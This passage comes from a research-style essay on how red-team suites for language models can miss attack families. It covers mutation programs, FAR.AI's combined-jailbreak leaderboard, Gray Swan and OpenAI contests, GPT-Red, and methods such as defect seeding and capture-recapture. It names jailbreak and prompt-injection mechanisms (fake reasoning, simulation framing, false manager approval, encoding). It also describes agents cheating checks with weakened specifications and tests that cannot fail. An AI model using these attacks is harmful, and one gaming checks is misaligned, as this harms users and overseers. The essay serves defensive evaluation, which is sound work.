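The starting attacks and the operators together determine what a mutation program can produce. If every starting attack is a single message, and every operator turns single messages into single messages, the program will only ever produce single messages. This is true of GPTFuzzer, because Yu and colleagues converted templates for longer conversations into single messages before they began. It could run for years without testing an attack that builds up over ten messages, or one hidden in a document that an assistant reads.

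The same reasoning applies to any property that all the starting attacks share and no operator changes. In practice, a program reaches even fewer attacks, because it has a limited budget and discards attacks as it runs. If a strong attack is three edits from the pool and the first two edits produce failures, GPTFuzzer discards the intermediate versions and never reaches it.

A grid cannot remove these limits, because its designer chooses the axes. If the toy suite's designers built a grid from their eight families and 20 seed requests, it would have 160 cells, and a program could fill them all without testing the ninth family. Even if the program produced an attack from that family, Rainbow Teaming's method would file it under the requested style, and the designers would have no sign that it was new.

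Mutation is much more useful within attack families. It can replace a few weak variants with many strong ones, which gives a fairer estimate of how well a system resists each family. It can also find effective combinations that people would not have time to try.

### Whether a language model brings in outside ideas

Modern operators are usually language models, which can write any text. A model asked to reword a role-play might introduce a technique that was not in the pool, perhaps drawn from an attack in its training data. If so, the limits of the starting attacks matter much less.

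*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this reply because it gave a language model unusual freedom. GPT-5 designed entire attack programs, each of which could use several models, a memory and feedback from the judge. It started with a collection of two existing designs. In each generation it wrote several new programs, and the one with the highest attack success rate joined the collection.

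Within six generations, GPT-5 had designed a program that succeeded on 96 percent of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B. The strongest published method in the comparison reached 60 percent. GPT-5's best design used techniques that neither starting program contained, such as rejecting answers that included typical refusal phrases. It also included its own mutation loop, which combined the most successful attacks and altered the results.

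But those ideas were already in the research literature, which GPT-5 had learned about in training. Yuan and colleagues found that the model kept reusing the same few techniques, which they consider an obstacle to finding new attacks. Over ten generations, all ten designs used attack templates as well as mutation and combination, and eight suppressed refusals.

The starting designs still mattered. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two, the search stopped improving after the second generation. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 also made the results worse.

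In another experiment, researchers rewarded programs for successful attacks that differed in meaning from earlier ones, and the attacks became more varied. This helps with repetition, but attacks with different subjects or settings can differ in meaning and still work by the same mechanism.

A language model can thus supply published attack families that a suite's designers have overlooked. There is much less evidence that it can find families nobody has published. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human competitors also found weaknesses that automated search missed. Models newer than GPT-5 may be better at inventing families, but this will be hard to test. If designers remove role-play from the pool and the model proposes it again, the model may be reproducing it from its training data.

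### FAR.AI's test of combined attacks

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has measured how much a program can achieve by combining known techniques without feedback. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, adapting most from papers, code collections and online communities and developing a few themselves. They rewrote published prompts because developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

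| Kind of technique | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story |
| Addition | 21 | Supports the request, for example with an appeal to authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer |

If any technique could be combined with any other, 67 techniques would form 2,211 pairs and 47,905 triples. Each attack in the study used one core strategy, any number of additions, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. Including or omitting each of the 21 additions gives about 2.1 million possibilities, and Timm and colleagues counted more than 100 million valid attacks in total.

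They ran 1,500 of these attacks against each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer put together the other 500. Both sets used the 23 core strategies about equally. The red teamer chose techniques that had worked well but did not tailor the attacks to any particular model.

The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each area had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical information, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on half, they ran it on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in any one area.

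| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with only 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. The attacks therefore account for nearly all of the successes.

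The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also worked across several areas more often. But the two sets of attacks tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and area. Across the ten combinations (two models and five areas), the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find different kinds of weakness.

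The expert red teamer was restricted to the same 67 techniques, so this conclusion does not cover what they would have found with a free choice of attack. The correlation also compares areas of harm, so it cannot show that the attacks in each area worked by the same mechanism.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two counts for Grok 4.5 and reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks. Each is a distinct combination of techniques, but many may share their most important ones, so fixing one weakness could stop dozens of jailbreaks. The cost estimates account for this by giving less weight to successful attacks that overlap. For example, two attacks that use five techniques between them and share three have an overlap of 3/5.

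The automated judge counted an attempt as successful only when three checks agreed. Measured against human verdicts on 600 answers, it marked 2.3 percent of failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of real successes. The 75 percent threshold is much stricter than it appears, because an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76 percent if the judge missed successes at that rate throughout.

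In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes, so an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. This may be part of the reason Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5. It can't be the only reason, because the older Grok 4.3 had ten by the same threshold, and the judge's error rate probably varies between attacks.

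The rule of three fits this study better than it fits the toy suite, because the program drew 1,000 attacks at random from a defined set. None was a universal jailbreak, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is about 0.3 percent. If the program was about equally likely to draw any valid attack, there could still be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, but they were not a random sample, so they cannot tighten the bound in the same way.

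FAR.AI calls its result a floor in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), partly because it tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. It also assumed a low-effort attacker with FAR.AI's tools, so the dollar figures compare models and are not market prices. Finally, it left out every method that adapts to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues expect such methods to be especially useful against well-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a kind of attack that FAR.AI considers weak against models like them.

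FAR.AI considers failure much more informative than success. A model that fails is open to known attacks that other developers already block. The 1,500 attacks are only a sample of the possible combinations of 67 techniques, so passing doesn't show that a model would resist the rest. One new optional technique could also roughly double the number of combinations, and none of the 1,500 attacks would have included it.

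## Why open submissions are needed to find blind spots

FAR.AI's program could combine only the 67 techniques it was given, so someone who knew of another technique would have had to contribute it. An open submission is an attack contributed by someone outside the design team, usually through a public competition or bounty.

### Competitions, bounties and invited groups

Anyone can enter a public competition, and the organisers set the targets, prizes and closing date. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a competition that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, in which people developed new prompt injections against specific defences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes the dataset of attacks that the organisers later released.

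A bounty programme such as 0DIN's has no closing date and pays for each finding it accepts, so it can receive an attack soon after somebody invents it. But its sponsor sees only what people choose to report, and cannot tell whether a month with few reports means that the system is strong or that few people tried to break it.

Invited groups are smaller, and the sponsor chooses their members, so even outsiders can take part only if someone thinks to invite them. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs a public competition platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted outsiders sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

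### The argument for people who have not seen the list

Outside reviewers usually start from the designers' list of attack families, and mutation programs start from the designers' attacks. Both can improve a suite, but the designers' choices influence which attacks they find. People who have never seen the list can test it more directly. If one of them succeeds with an attack that fits no family on the list, the list has a gap.

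Reviewers and language models can sometimes supply a missing attack family too, but organisers have to choose them, while an open contest also attracts people no organiser would have chosen. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

The organisers' expectations also limit what contestants can find. Gray Swan's contests specify the harmful action, the test environment and the rules for success. Such a contest can reveal attack mechanisms missing from the suite, but not kinds of harm that the organisers never considered.

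### What the Gray Swan contests found

The largest contest of 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April. Gray Swan organised it with the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. Contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. The organisers hid the names of the 22 models. They wrote 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records, and released them in four weekly waves. An AI judge scored each attack immediately, and contestants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes.

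According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 percent) succeeded. The average success rate per user session was 12.7 percent. It was 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1 percent for instructions hidden in material the agent read. Contestants eventually succeeded against every model and in every scenario.

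These totals show that determined outsiders can break current systems, but not that they bring new attack families, because nobody had fixed a list of families beforehand and compared the submissions with it. Many successes were also near-copies of each other. The organisers found groups of similar attacks that worked across several models and scenarios with very small changes.

A second contest, the 13-model one that NIST reported on, ran in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize pool. It focused on hidden instructions and required the agent's final answer to conceal the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

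Dziemian and colleagues built their list of attack strategies from the submissions instead of sorting the submissions into an existing list. A language model described the strategies in every submission, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. A program grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, another model reduced the clusters to a short list, and the researchers edited it to 27 strategies. A list made this way can include strategies the organisers did not expect. But reducing nearly 1,000 clusters to 27 strategies could also have removed small, unusual clusters, where a blind spot would probably appear.

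The most widely effective group of attacks in the contest persuaded agents that they were inside a simulation with its own controls. One participant submitted all 63 attacks in the group, which were nearly identical and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the contest might have missed this attack template.

### An attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen

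The history of one attack family gives more direct evidence that outsiders can fill gaps in designers' knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI said the model had found a type of attack the company's researchers had not seen before. The attacker writes text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's claim as something it has already worked out.

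After the article appeared, researchers unconnected to OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that they had found a very similar attack around the same time. It was part of their winning entry in a public contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs, and updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

Contestants had used the same general idea even earlier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists fake reasoning among the most common strategies in the contest of March and April 2025. In the late-2025 contest, fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies. The versions may differ in important details, but outsiders had supplied attacks of this kind before OpenAI presented its own as new. OpenAI had sponsored the spring contest, so apparently an attack can be collected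 without the people who need to know about it hearing of it.

The case does not show that only outsiders could have found the attack, since GPT-Red found it too.

### The Arena in 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn describes it as the company's largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios each week until 2 November.

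A different contest, Hazard Hunt November '26, followed from 16 to 27 November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent for the hardest model to 11.4 percent for the easiest. Only 1,179 participants, about one in four, succeeded at all.

The Arena has held 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. These totals don't measure how many different attack mechanisms were used. In principle, all 157,308 successful attacks in November could have come from families that an ordinary suite already tests.

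### Whether automated attackers have made contests unnecessary

In 2024, the usual argument for human attackers was that they succeeded more often. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people succeeded on more than 70 percent of HarmBench requests against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated attack. The researchers collected 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts in total, about five each, whereas the automated methods sent only one message. The comparison therefore cannot separate human skill from the advantage of several turns. People also did better than automated search in the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues.

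GPT-Red has reversed that result for at least one type of attack. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve by competing. GPT-Red can try an attack on the target, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the late-2025 contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and human red teamers in 13 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

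The human figure comes from attacks that contestants had written earlier. The contest covered 13 models, so some of those attacks may have been written for a different target, which would make the comparison unfair to people. But the gap is large, and Wallace and colleagues found that even an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human attacks when it wrote one attack per scenario without testing it first. The success rate is therefore no longer a good argument for human contests.

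Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover, which is another reason to accept open submissions. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation and not yet very good at using images. OpenAI also chose GPT-Red's goals and the places where it could insert text. In the prompt-injection training, for example, GPT-Red could alter only one tool response or a limited set of files.

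OpenAI sometimes uses GPT-Red to find all the variations of an attack that a person invented. This division of labour is sensible because one new family from an outsider can become hundreds of strong variants. Outsiders can also bring their own programs. In the AgentBeats Security Arena, which the cloud company Lambda ran with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, 22 teams built automated attackers and defenders on the same open model. Finding blind spots depends on having different people design the search without seeing the suite's list.

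### Objections and possible remedies

Contestants mostly reuse public techniques. In the late-2025 contest, the second most successful strategy was telling the agent to stop thinking critically, and the third was offering it rewards or punishments. Researchers had discussed both forms of persuasion long before. Dziemian and colleagues say participants may have written similar templates because they knew the same techniques. This reuse makes contests inefficient, but they are still useful because a suite's designers need only a few attacks that fit no family.

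Finding those few among thousands of copies is harder. Dziemian and colleagues removed attacks with identical text, but a copy with one letter changed would still have counted as a separate attack. Organisers should therefore group submissions by mechanism before counting them. They can also recruit people who are less likely to know the same tricks. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a contest for image generators whose second round involved communities in Sub-Saharan Africa, partly to find problems that standard tests may overlook.

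Prizes can make the repetition worse. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules of the spring 2025 contest, which divided the money as follows:

| Reason for payment | Prize money |
|---|---|
| Ranking by number of successes | $86,000 |
| Equal share for each success | $45,000 |
| First to succeed at every goal in a wave on one model | $25,800 |
| Finding harmless requests that a model refused | $10,000 |
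| First success by a new participant | $5,000 |

None of these prizes required a new method. A contestant with one template that worked on many models could earn more by reusing it than by looking for another. The rules required the harmless requests to be meaningfully distinct, but not the attacks. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* tells customers that participants have an incentive to find new attacks instead of repeating known ones. In 2025 that incentive was only indirect, because contestants had to try something else when models resisted known attacks.

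Other contests have rewarded novelty or importance. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes the August 2025 contest in which OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unidentified vulnerabilities. *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (MCML, 2025) reports that the contest attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries, so a novelty requirement need not keep people away. The 2024 DEF CON contest focused on major flaws in a model rather than isolated jailbreaks, and CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* says its grand prize went to the best single submission.

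In the AI Cyber Challenge, a software-security contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted flaws in real programs for contestants' systems to find. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), contestants could also score by demonstrating flaws that the organisers had not planted. An attack contest could similarly reward both attacks from known families and attacks that its organisers had not expected.

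Another objection is that contestants may attack a different system from the one customers use. In the late-2025 contest, the organisers switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, which may change how easily an attack works. When they later tested Kimi K2 both ways on attacks saved from the contest, 35 percent succeeded without reasoning and 30 percent with it. Contestants could also see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually cannot. These differences make contest success rates poor estimates of real-world rates. They matter less for finding new attack families, as long as testers repeat every unfamiliar attack on the deployed version, with its filters and monitoring, before drawing conclusions about that product.

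Some subjects are too dangerous for an open contest, because a successful attack could give the contestant instructions for a weapon. Even with less sensitive material, Li and colleagues withheld some of their jailbreaks and checked the release against American export controls. Vetted testers can test these subjects under confidentiality, but a small group with similar training will tend to overlook the same attacks. A partial remedy is to run the public contest with less harmful goals and let vetted testers try the new attack methods it uncovers on the dangerous ones. The vetted testers should also search for their own attacks without seeing the suite's list, because an attack that depends on specialist knowledge may have no harmless equivalent.

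Fredrikson also told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because testing agents requires more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Gray Swan's membership figures don't measure how many people have that skill. The Arena's channel on Discord, a chat service, grew to about 15,000 people and has not shrunk, and Gray Swan (2026) puts its community at more than 23,000. Fewer than 1,200 people succeeded in the November contest, and there is no comparable earlier count to show whether that number is rising or falling. To enlarge the pool of capable attackers, Gray Swan trains newcomers with beginner challenges and certificates, and invites the best performers to paid testing work. Fredrikson thinks that even an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

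### A contest that would test a suite

None of the contests above compared its submissions with a list of attack families that the organisers had fixed and kept secret. In a contest designed to test a suite, the designers would first write down their families and the rules for placing attacks in them, then give a copy to someone outside the team. This would stop them from quietly widening a definition after seeing a submission that did not fit.

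Contestants would receive the goals, the rules for success and access to the system, but no list of attack families and no sample attacks. People who receive a list will probably produce good examples of the families on it rather than look for new ones. Results from AgentBeats show how strongly people can adapt to what they see. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that two teams moved at least 13 places between the public scenarios and a hidden set. The team that fell had built its attacker to recognise the type of scenario and choose a specialised attack, while the team that rose had used general attack mechanisms.

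The organisers should also let contestants propose their own goals. Experts would have to judge these entries by hand, which is expensive, but a contest with only preset goals can't test the suite's assumptions about harm.

Contestants could earn a small, fixed amount for every valid success, up to a limit per person for each mechanism. A much larger prize would go to the first person to submit an attack that fits none of the listed families. Contestants would not know the list, so they couldn't aim for the gaps directly, but they would gain more from trying several unrelated ideas than from repeating one.

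Organisers also need to record failed attempts, the total number of attempts, the time spent, the exact version of the system and, where contestants know it, the source of the idea. Three successes in ten attempts suggest a serious weakness, while three in 10,000 may be luck. If no submission uses images, a record of failures shows whether contestants tried images and failed or never tried them.

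Failed attacks can be informative even when they resemble successful ones. Lambda found that about 9 percent of the 1,433 winning attacks in AgentBeats had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. A classifier given both versions can better identify what made the attack work.

Finally, people who do not know where an attack came from should classify it. Designers may be tempted to fit a surprising attack into an existing family, while contestants who want the novelty prize have an incentive to call their attacks new. To hide the source, organisers can mix the submissions with attacks from the suite. Two people should classify each attack separately under the written rules, and a third should settle disagreements.

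A program could help sort large collections, but it may measure the wrong kind of novelty. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an attack's novelty by its distance from starting attacks, public benchmark patterns and known families. That score may be too high for an old mechanism in an unusual setting, or too low for a new one in familiar words. AgentBeats had examples of the first problem, such as invented approvals, which worked both on an agent that approved expenses and on one that ordered industrial supplies.

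### If 60 of 500 successes fit no family

Suppose that such a contest produces 500 successful submissions and that 60 of them fit no family on the designers' list:

60 / 500 = 12%

So 12 percent of the contest's successful submissions lie outside the suite's list. Some of the 60 may be classification errors, and the suite's own attacks, which all belong to listed families, can help estimate how many. Suppose the classifiers also failed to place 5 percent of those attacks. If they failed at the same rate on submissions from listed families, and recognised every attack that was truly outside the list, about 23 of the 60 would be errors. The other 37, or 7 percent of the successes, would be outside the list.

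The percentage also depends on what the organisers count. In this invented example, all four rows describe the same contest, before any correction for errors:

| What the organisers count | Total | Outside the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful submissions | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Distinct attacks, after merging near-copies | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Contestants, by whether they submitted an attack outside the list | 80 | 4 | 5% |
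| Attack mechanisms | 11 | 3 | 27% |

The first row gives extra weight to contestants who submit many versions of one attack. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which studies how models exploit loopholes in rules, uses a measure closer to the second row. It removes near-duplicate strategies before calculating the share that no known fix covers. The last row is the most useful to designers deciding how many families to add, but it depends on where they draw the lines between mechanisms.

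None of these figures measures the share of all possible attacks that the suite misses, because the 500 successes are not a random sample of those attacks. They come from the people who happened to enter, competing for particular prizes in a limited time. If the organisers doubled the prize for novelty, contestants might spend more time on unusual ideas, and the share of successes outside the list might rise to 20 percent even if the suite and the system stayed the same.

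The count also leaves out attacks that failed on this system but would work on another, and attacks nobody thought to try. There is no agreed total to divide by, since anyone can reword an attack into endless variants. For the same reasons, 12 percent is not the share of real attackers' attempts that would fall outside the list.

The 60 submissions are still valuable, because testers need to reproduce only one of them and confirm that it fits no family to prove that the list is incomplete. Even if all 500 submissions had fitted the list, it could still have been missing a family.

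## How to estimate what a suite misses

A contest can show that a suite's list of attack families is incomplete. Designers also need to know roughly how much is missing, because a list that lacks two rare families needs less work than one that lacks half of what attackers do. The figures they publish most often are little help in estimating this.

### Why the usual figures do not measure blind spots

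The number of attacks in a suite mostly measures effort, because designers can increase it by writing more variants of attack families already in the suite.

Diversity scores usually measure differences in wording or meaning, but attacks that share a single mechanism can differ in these ways too. A score that compared mechanisms would be better, but it would still describe only the attacks in the suite. Nobody knows what a complete suite would score, so designers can't tell from a high score how much their suite misses.

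Coverage has a known maximum, but that maximum depends on the designers' own list of attack families. Suppose the list has ten families and the suite tests eight, for coverage of 80 percent. If the designers reclassify the two untested families as subtypes of tested ones, coverage rises to 100 percent without any new tests.

Software engineers have studied a similar figure, code coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests run. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites an experiment by Inozemtseva and Holmes with 31,000 sets of tests for five programs. After controlling for the number of tests, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the share of planted faults that the tests caught. One reason is that a test can run a statement without checking the result. In another case that Hill cites, tests ran 83 percent of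 the statements in a program that interprets text, but checked none of its interpretations. An attack suite has the same problem if it covers a family with only one weak variant, or with a judge that can't detect when the family's attacks succeed.

Three other methods come closer to estimating what a suite misses. Testers can plant weaknesses and count how many the suite finds, compare the results of independent searches, or count the kinds of attack that have appeared only once.

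### Planting weaknesses

Defect seeding means planting known weaknesses in a system to see whether the suite finds them. A tester might switch off a filter, give an assistant a permission it should not have, or train the model to comply with requests in an unusual format. The suite finds a planted weakness if one of its attacks succeeds on the altered system but fails on the original.

Suppose a suite finds 15 of 20 planted weaknesses, along with 9 real ones. If it finds real weaknesses at the same rate as planted ones, the estimated number of real weaknesses is:

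9 / (15/20) = 12

Testers can estimate what a suite misses by planting weaknesses in a system and measuring what share of them the suite finds. If it finds 75 percent of the planted weaknesses and nine real ones, there are about 12 real weaknesses and it has missed about three. This assumes that planted weaknesses are as hard to find as real ones. If the suite actually finds only 30 percent of real weaknesses, there are about 30 of them and it has missed 21. People who know the suite may plant weaknesses that suit it, so someone who has not seen it should do the planting.

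Software engineers have automated this process. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and puts one small error in each. Unlike attack mutation, this alters the system rather than the tests. Hill traces the method to work by Hamlet and by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (Ennahbaoui and El Hajji, 2013) gives the example of a program that returns the smaller of two numbers. Replacing a "less than" sign with a "greater than" sign makes it return the larger one. A test with 3 and 5 would catch this mutant, but a test with 4 and 4 would not.

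The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Engineers first remove any mutant that behaves exactly like the original program, because no test could catch it.

The best evidence on whether planted faults (mutants) resemble real ones comes from a study by Just and colleagues, who examined 357 real faults in five programs. For 73 percent of these, tests that could catch common types of mutant also tended to catch the real fault. For 17 percent, no mutant was a good substitute for the real fault. Mutation scores are therefore informative about ordinary software, but they leave out a substantial minority of real faults. The match may be worse for language models, whose weaknesses come largely from training and not from individual lines of code.

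Ennahbaoui and El Hajji proposed using mutants to grade penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a system with known methods. A tester could create a mutant by removing the code that checks users' input or access rights, then see whether the attacks succeed. When an attack in any suite fails, either the system resisted it or the attack was badly made. Trying the attack on a system with a planted weakness can show which is more likely.

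### An audit that deleted safeguards one at a time

Hill's own study, published in August 2026, shows how much seeding can reveal about tests that seem thorough. Hill had written a verifier, a program that checks whether the headline numbers in a package of evidence match the files behind them. An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, got it to accept false numbers by replacing one file with the word "null". The verifier then had nothing to compare the numbers with, so it found no mismatch and approved the package.

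Hill adopted D'Erme's fix and found four more forgeries by hand. To learn how much of the verifier the existing tests protected, Hill then listed its 112 refusal checks, the statements that reject a package for a particular reason. Hill deleted them one at a time, and after each deletion reran 114 tests and tried 16 deliberately tampered packages. Only 37 of the deletions caused a failure, so neither the tests nor the packages would have revealed the loss of any one of the other 75 checks.

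The 16 tampered packages were meant to prove that the verifier could reject forgeries. On their own, they caught 10 of the 112 deletions and could not have caught more than 16, because each package can expose at most one deletion. Hill calls them "a map of my own threat model", since each contained a forgery that Hill had already imagined.

| Stage | Refusal checks | Deletions that the tests caught |
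|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 112 | 37 |
| After Hill repaired the four forgeries | 119 | 39 |
| After Hill wrote tests for the unprotected checks | 119 | 112 |

Repairing the known forgeries hardly changed the score. Among the original 112 checks, the number of deletions caught stayed at 37, and the repairs added seven new checks that were mostly untested. The later improvement was much larger, but Hill points out that this was partly because each new test was designed to catch a particular deletion.

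The score eventually reached 143 out of 143, but D'Erme still found a way to get a misleading package accepted. The package contained a link to a file outside it, which the verifier had no check for. Deleting checks shows whether the tests cover existing safeguards, but not whether a safeguard is missing. In an AI system, testers could switch off each filter in turn to learn whether the suite exercises it, but this wouldn't tell them whether the system needs another filter.

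Hill also got a perfect score by mistake in one run. Two tests had been failing before Hill deleted anything, so all 119 deletions appeared to cause a failure. Testers of AI systems can make the same error if they do not run the suite on the unaltered system first, because an attack that already succeeds there will seem to find every weakness they plant.

The study is limited to one program, and Hill wrote the program, the tests and the measuring tool. Some of the 75 unprotected checks may also have been redundant, although Hill later found only five lines that no package could trigger.

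### Planted cheating and empty tests

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports a test with more varied defects. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, built a system in which AI agents write programs that check mathematical proofs. An agent might cheat, for example by weakening the specification it is supposed to meet, so automatic checks inspect its work. Philipp planted examples of cheating and error to see which ones these checks would accept:

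| Planted defect | Number | Accepted before repairs | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Change to a locked specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden command to skip verification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error in translating a program for the proof software | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |

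The seven tests that could not fail included one with no content, one that the system skipped and one that compared a file with itself. All seven passed at first, but none passed after Philipp added a check for such tests.

Of the 61 planted defects, 14 got through, or 23 percent. But 39 of the 61 were translation errors, which the existing checks always stopped. Of the other 22, 14 got through, or 64 percent. A single detection rate can therefore depend more on the mix of planted defects than on the checks, so testers should report a separate rate for each kind of defect.

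The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear, because Philipp wrote the repairs for these defects. For example, after Philipp repaired the first defect in the code that prints the verdict, an outside reviewer produced two variants that got past the repair. Philipp also acknowledges that seeding covers only attacks that people can name.

### GreyZone's tests of red-teaming services

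Companies can buy or download red-teaming services, which are programs that generate attacks and run them against an AI application. If a service finds nothing, its user cannot tell whether the application is strong or the service is weak. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests these services.

GreyZone, published in November 2026, uses ten open-source applications that other developers built for practical use, including a coding assistant, an email agent and a trading agent. Many earlier benchmarks put the agent in an environment designed for the test, which may lack the permissions and work routines that affect whether an attack succeeds. GreyZone keeps the applications' permissions and work routines but simulates some outside services, so testers can repeat an attack without sending real email or making real trades.

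The benchmark has 46 scenarios across the ten applications. Each scenario specifies the starting conditions, the security rule, the attacker's goal and what the attacker may do. The judge looks for evidence in the application's records, such as an email that contains private data, rather than relying on the service's claim of success. Four services can connect to the benchmark: Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam.

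The results published so far cover only two runs, both with Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo posed as a collaborator and sent a coding assistant ten messages, but failed to get it to reveal a secret access key. In the other, Promptfoo asked a workplace assistant for figures from a confidential memo. The assistant refused at first but later accepted a false claim that a manager had approved the request. After the fifth message, the assistant got the figures from another AI agent and posted them in a group chat.

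Two runs are far too few to compare services or estimate how much they miss. Even with more runs, nobody would know which of GreyZone's 46 scenarios a perfect attacker could win, because nobody planted its weaknesses. Planting a weakness in the coding assistant would show whether Promptfoo could find it. If another service obtained the key under the same conditions, that would show that Promptfoo had missed something.

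### Overlap between independent searches

Comparing searches in this way can also estimate what all of them missed. The method comes from biology. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) describes how biologists catch animals, mark them, release them and set their traps again. The share of marked animals in the later catch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors had overlooked.

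For an attack suite, the designers' list can serve as the first catch and a list from outsiders as the second. Suppose the designers find 30 kinds of attack, the outsiders find 24, and 12 kinds appear on both lists. The designers already had half of what the outsiders found. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all the kinds that exist, the designers have found about half of everything, so the total is about 60. In general, if the two searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ kinds and share *m*:

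total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

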